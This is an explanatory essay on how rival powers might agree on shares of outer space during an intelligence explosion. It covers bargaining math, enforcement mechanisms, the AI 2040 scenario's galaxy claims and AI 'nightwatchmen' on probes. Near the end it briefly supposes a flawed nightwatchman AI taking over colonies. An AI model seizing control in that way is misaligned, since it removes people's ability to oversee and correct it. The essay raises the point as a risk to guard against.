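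Forethought describes a small effort so far, a six-month fellowship with three full-time scholars and support equivalent to one or two more people. It is less confident in this project than in the others on its list, because space may become important only late in an intelligence explosion. MacAskill expects there may then be only a few years between people realising that widespread settlement is coming and the first settlers leaving, less time than Intelsat took to replace its interim agreements.

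## Agreeing on shares of space before anyone has won

If the loser of the race for superintelligence could count on a large part of space, both sides would have less reason to rush. In the earlier toy model, giving the loser 40% of an enormous prize cuts the risk of disaster from 63% to 18%. 80,000 Hours suggests allocating property in space in advance, since a serious delay to expansion might require more cooperation than governments and companies will give. But rivals only have a strong reason to promise the loser a share while either could still lose.

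### Bargaining while either side could lose

A homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. In its example, each country has 10 units of resources today. If one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, it ends up with 10,000 units and the other with 1. Both countries have satiable values of the logarithmic kind described earlier, so a country with a chance p of winning finds the gamble exactly as good as a guaranteed

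10,000^p units.

At even odds, each country would settle for only 100 units. If the two agree to take 5,000 each, both get fifty times that much.

The same formula shows what happens as one side pulls ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
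| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an even split to a race until the leader's chance of winning reaches about 92%. After that, the leader wants more than half, and once it is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to offer anything. Two rivals at even odds who expect to learn next year that one of them has a 90% chance of winning should therefore sign an agreement now, before either knows which of them will be ahead.

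They also have to roughly agree on their odds of winning. If each believed it had a 95% chance, each would demand about 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and no deal would be possible.

The real odds may already be uneven. Astral Codex Ten expects China to be open to a joint AI agreement partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. By the same reasoning, a tie is worth less to the United States. Current American politics doesn't favour a tie either. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that the president asserted America's right to develop and settle the solar system under its own law. After telling voters this, the government would have trouble persuading them to accept a treaty that gives China a large share of space.

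### Holding the winner to its word

Nobody could enforce a promise to share space, or a ban on expansion, against a winner strong enough to defeat everyone else.

Forethought's example also gives a rough idea of when a country would cheat. If a country holds 5,000 units under the deal, and would have 10,000 after cheating successfully or 1 after failing, it should cheat only when it thinks it has a better than 92% chance of success. With linear values, it should cheat at any chance above 50%. The two sides therefore need an arrangement that prevents either from ever becoming that confident.

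One way is for both sides to grow in step. Each side watches the other's industry and forces, and responds to small violations before they add up to a large advantage. This can work if each side can see enough of what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons relied on satellites and inspections for this kind of monitoring. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side would stay vulnerable to the other and have less reason to attack.

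But small differences in growth would matter a great deal. Astral Codex Ten points out that if America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow ninefold in ten years. Rivals who wanted to stay level would have to limit growth. 80,000 Hours' interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes a proposal to limit growth to one doubling a year. Countries would enforce the limit by capping computing power and trading permits for it.

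Kokotajlo's plan also makes each side hand over something valuable as security. Any data centres built after the deal would have kill switches that the rival controls, or would stand in a third country where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. A country that broke the deal would lose the computing power it had gained since signing. This is a clever way to deter cheating on AI, but it would not work once the main prize was a factory on an asteroid that the rival couldn't reach.

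The monitoring might also not protect the agreement for long enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, thinks inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. It estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That may be enough time to make AI safer, but an agreement about galaxies has to last far longer. In the group's scenario, the two countries address this around 2040 by giving trusted AI systems the final say over weapons such as nuclear missiles, so that no later leader can use those weapons to overturn the deal.

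Forethought describes several similar mechanisms. Each country could put AI systems in charge of retaliation. These would resemble the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for answering a nuclear attack, but could also respond in proportion to small violations. Each country could also install AI systems that would damage its own industry if it cheated. Its rival would need to check that these systems work as claimed. Or the two countries could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to punish either of them. Human police with that much power would be a tempting target for a takeover, but Forethought hopes a jointly designed AI would be harder to corrupt. The rivals could also merge some functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and currency, until a fight would badly hurt both.

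A winner might comply with a deal but make the loser's share useless by blocking its launches, so that it can't collect its asteroids. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that occupying the best orbits and lunar sites would add only 5–7% to a rival's costs. Interceptors that shoot down rockets as they leave Earth are a more serious threat. Attempting a full blockade might cost $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years, which the United States could afford. A treaty on shares would therefore need to limit these interceptors or give both sides some control over them.

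Rivals could divide only the parts of space they expect to use within 20 years, under an agreement that then expires. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign, since nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. But as a 20-year agreement neared its end, both sides might start racing again, because whoever was stronger when it expired could demand better terms.

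Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would hold two great powers to a deal, but is more hopeful than not. The loser of the race would also have to survive on Earth to enjoy its share. In an earlier piece for Forethought, Will MacAskill suggests working to protect national sovereignty after AGI arrives, so that other countries feel less need to race to build it.

### How *AI 2040* would divide the galaxies

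The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a path in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its epilogue and a supplement on space, which the group lists under "speculative analysis", describe what might happen to the galaxies afterwards. The group estimates a 5–20% chance that anything like the whole plan will happen.

Under the plan, people receive claims to resources in space. A reader of *ai 2040 plan a*, the Alignment Forum post that announced the scenario, calls these claims "tickets" and estimates that the average one covers a ten-billionth of what humanity could reach, or about one galaxy. People who have no use for a galaxy could sell it for assets on Earth to people who want more. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, but describes the idea as somewhat paternalistic.

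They also consider releasing space in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The epilogue mentions reserving 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically.

Owners could mostly do as they liked with their galaxies, subject to universal rules against things like slavery and torture. To apply these rules, someone would have to decide which digital minds can suffer and what counts as suffering for them. According to the supplement, finding the precise limits "might take non-trivial reflection" by superintelligent AI. When a reader questioned how much the plan relied on this, one author replied that AI systems might be good enough philosophers to solve nearly all such problems, but conceded that building such systems may be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

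The supplement also warns against dividing space by bargaining power. If people expect to get whatever their strength allows, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce its risks. A vague promise to "share fairly later" has this problem, because every extra data centre would improve its owner's position in the later talks. Agreeing on a fixed percentage would avoid it, as long as both sides believe the agreement will hold. They would still argue over whether to divide space by population, by economic output or evenly, but they could do so before superintelligence raised the stakes.

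### Whether people should be able to sell their galaxies

Some critics think the plan would recreate the problem it is meant to solve. If money can buy galaxies, people who are rich when the sales begin will end up with most of them. That gives everyone a reason to grab wealth now, including by opposing safety rules that might delay a payout. The reward for altruism may not help much, because few people would count on getting it and others would learn to look generous.

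How unequal the result would be depends on how many people sell. The reader who described the tickets doubted that most would, since the plan creates so much new wealth that there might not be enough money on Earth to buy it. Even if buyers spent $400 trillion, Tom Davidson's rough figure for the world's physical capital, on 10 billion galaxies, they would pay only $40,000 for each. Many people would refuse that price, but plenty of poor people would take it.

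Russia tried something similar in the 1990s, when it gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Inflation was ruining people's savings and few understood shares, so most sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the country's industry. People in *AI 2040* would be less desperate. Astral Codex Ten describes a citizens' dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year per person by 2035. With that income, nobody would have to sell a galaxy to eat, although they might still badly underestimate its value.

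A stricter rule would make shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or grant thousand-year leases on them. Many countries ban the sale of organs, and American law prevents people from signing away their Social Security benefits. Under this rule, a billionaire couldn't use a fortune made in the AI boom to buy a thousand galaxies, and so would have less reason to rush the development of AI.

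The rule would also block trades that help both sides. In one of Forethought's examples, Bill cares about each extra star more than Beth does. Beth agrees to pay Bill if governments open space to private owners by 2060, and Bill agrees to pay Beth if they don't. Bill can expect to own more of space, and Beth is protected if the boom never comes. Forethought would like to allow some of these trades, because people with impartial moral goals could use them to gain influence where they think it matters most. But the trades would also shift ownership of space towards people who never feel they have enough, who may have the strongest motive to race.

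Courts may limit such trades. If a government auctioned the stars, Beth and Bill could each leave money with a third party today. (Auctioning radio frequencies once sounded ridiculous too, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million.) If the government instead gave every citizen free "star credits", today's money would be worth little compared with the credits, so Beth and Bill would have to promise credits they didn't yet own. Courts in most common-law countries wouldn't enforce that promise.

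Forethought suggests a compromise in which nobody may commit more than, say, 10% of their future claim. Someone with a claim to one galaxy who sold unwisely would then still keep at least 90% of it.

Holding back most of space for later rounds is another way to avoid freezing today's inequality. People could correct a bad first division, and those not yet alive could take part. The size of the first round matters because even ten per cent of the reachable universe is about a billion galaxies. One critic of the plan would instead start with everything within 1,000 light years, roughly 10 million of the reachable universe's 10²¹ stars, and assign more distant shells of space through later contests or civic decisions.

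Later rounds also have problems. If each person gets an equal share, people could make millions of copies of themselves before the next round to claim more, so the rules would have to count a person and all their copies as one. Somebody also has to keep the unassigned galaxies empty until then. And if the winners of the first round become strong enough to dictate the second, holding galaxies in reserve won't protect anyone.

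For the race on Earth, inalienable shares look more useful than later rounds, because they prevent people from using wealth they gain now to own more of space later. Later rounds do this only if early winners can't use what they have to win again. The two ideas could be combined by giving a person an inalienable right to a fixed part of every future round. Neither does much to stop governments from taking over their citizens' shares, whatever the rules say about selling.

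### Dividing space before deciding what to do with it

Early deals also require people to make permanent decisions before they understand them. Societies don't let children sign long employment contracts, because children may not appreciate what they are giving up. Adults who sign away stars in 2030 might be in the same position. Forethought worries that they will later see that the deal was unwise even given what they knew when they signed it, and will have no way to earn the wealth back once AI does all the work. It distinguishes this from the ordinary regret of someone who paid for fire insurance for years and never had a fire.

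Forethought considers letting people make these deals only after they pass a test showing they understand them, and letting courts cancel deals that were clearly foolish from the start. The parties could also agree to let a future AI model cancel their deal if it judged that they had reasoned badly. Someone would still have to distinguish foolish deals from unlucky ones, and the people most likely to make terrible deals are probably the least likely to ask for a clause that lets an AI cancel them.

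A treaty could avoid much of this problem by covering only who owns what and leaving the use of each share for later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument in a 2021 essay, *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition*. By deliberation he means working out what we want by thinking, learning and talking to each other. Competition, such as making money, campaigning or fighting, can distort deliberation by pushing people to adopt whatever views and tools help them win. He thinks it would be very hard to stop all competition while people deliberate. Instead, AI systems that people can trust could compete for them, protecting their resources and safety while they take as long as they like to decide how to use those resources.

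Agreeing on shares in advance would serve the same purpose with less effort. A country guaranteed 40% of space could spend a century debating what to do with it without falling behind. Without a guarantee, its AI systems would have to keep fighting for its position, and a country with weaker AI might lose everything while its citizens were still debating.

Some people might want to make deals that depend on the outcome of that thinking. Forethought imagines Annie, who would care far more about having resources if moral realism were true, meaning that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. Whether it's true matters less to Adam, so he agrees to pay her if long reflection by AI systems supports moral realism, and she agrees to pay him if it doesn't. They would have to choose the AI model and the exact question in advance. This would do little to slow a race between governments,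 but it's another deal that people can make only while they don't know the answer.

### A share for a dictatorship

If China receives a large share of space, its government could end up ruling far more people than have ever lived, for billions of years. The same would be true of any other dictatorship that signed. People who worry about this object that agreeing on shares in advance would give a dictatorship territory it might never have won.

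A race could be worse, though. At even odds, it would give the dictatorship half of space on average, the same as an even split, but with a 50% chance that the dictatorship gets everything. If the democracy had an 80% chance of winning, an even split would raise the dictatorship's average share from 20% to 50%, while an 80:20 split would leave it unchanged. Someone who most fears a single tyrant ruling everywhere should therefore prefer a split, but someone who wants at least a chance of a universe without tyranny might prefer the race if they trust their own side to stay free after winning. MacAskill doubts that they should, because even a democracy could become autocratic once its government no longer needs human workers or soldiers.

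Forethought adds that with two systems, people can at least compare them and perhaps move from one to the other. Moving would require a right to leave, and one participant in the Alignment Forum discussion suggested adding exit rights to the rules against slavery and torture. A dictator might refuse to sign a treaty that let everyone leave, so the negotiators might have to choose between stronger rights and a better chance of agreement.

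The same discussion covered religious and political fanatics, who would get galaxies too. One side compared the plan to religious toleration, which replaced centuries of war and worked better than most other deals people had tried. They also expected settlers' beliefs to change within a few hundred years, as beliefs usually have. Another reader answered that believers might tell their AI systems to keep them faithful and compete to show how loyal they were. If the AI did this well, the beliefs of 2040 might never change. A rule against brainwashing could help, but it would be even harder to write than a rule against torture.

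### An AI enforcer on every probe

These shares and rules would mean little in a distant galaxy unless somebody there enforced them. The *AI 2040* supplement briefly suggests that every probe sent to another star should carry a "nightwatchman", and Forethought developed this into the proposal described earlier.

The paper argues that defending every star against invasion isn't enough, even if defenders have the advantage, because a single colony could harm all the others without invading them. For example, it might be possible to trigger "false vacuum decay", a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows if physics allows this. But with 10²¹ stars to settle, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that any given colony tries something terrible would produce about a billion attempts. A colony could also create vast suffering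 that its neighbours couldn't stop.

A nightwatchman could also make deals possible between parties too far apart to rely on each other's promises. Suppose Earl on Earth agrees to spend some of his resources on Andy's favourite cause, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run computer copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for more than two million years. A nightwatchman in each place could check that both were keeping the bargain. It might also collect taxes for things that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens.

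To do any of this, the nightwatchman would probably have to monitor industry, new AI systems and how people used their computers. It would have to travel with the first probes, since colonists who had already settled without one could refuse it. Forethought therefore accepts that the first launches might have to wait until people have chosen the rules and understand the dangers of very advanced technology.

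The authors regard those rules as a form of lock-in. If the rules are too broad and too hard to change, they could stop moral progress forever, and if they are too narrow or too easy to change, someone will find a way around them. Forethought suggests sending updates when everyone votes for a new rule or when scientists discover a new danger. But an update takes at least a billion years to reach a colony a billion light years away, and collecting votes from there takes at least as long. Whoever wrote the first version would have enormous influence, so rivals who had agreed on shares might still race to write the rules. They would need to settle the shares and the rules in the same agreement.

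The proposal also creates the single point of failure mentioned earlier. If every nightwatchman had the same design and that design had a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing everything would be 1%. With 100 independent designs, each with the same risk, the chance that at least one was faulty would be 63%. The loss might be only a hundredth of space if the faulty AI merely took over its own colonies, but a single failure could destroy everything if it let somebody trigger vacuum decay.

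Many people would also hate to live under such a system, however little it interfered with them. Forethought says nobody should trust a government with this power today, because governments can use tools for catching terrorists against their critics. A nightwatchman could use lighter surveillance for minor matters such as unpaid taxes. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect each other. Most of the people who will ever live might be born after that point, but a colony that wanted to torture people could also wait until then.
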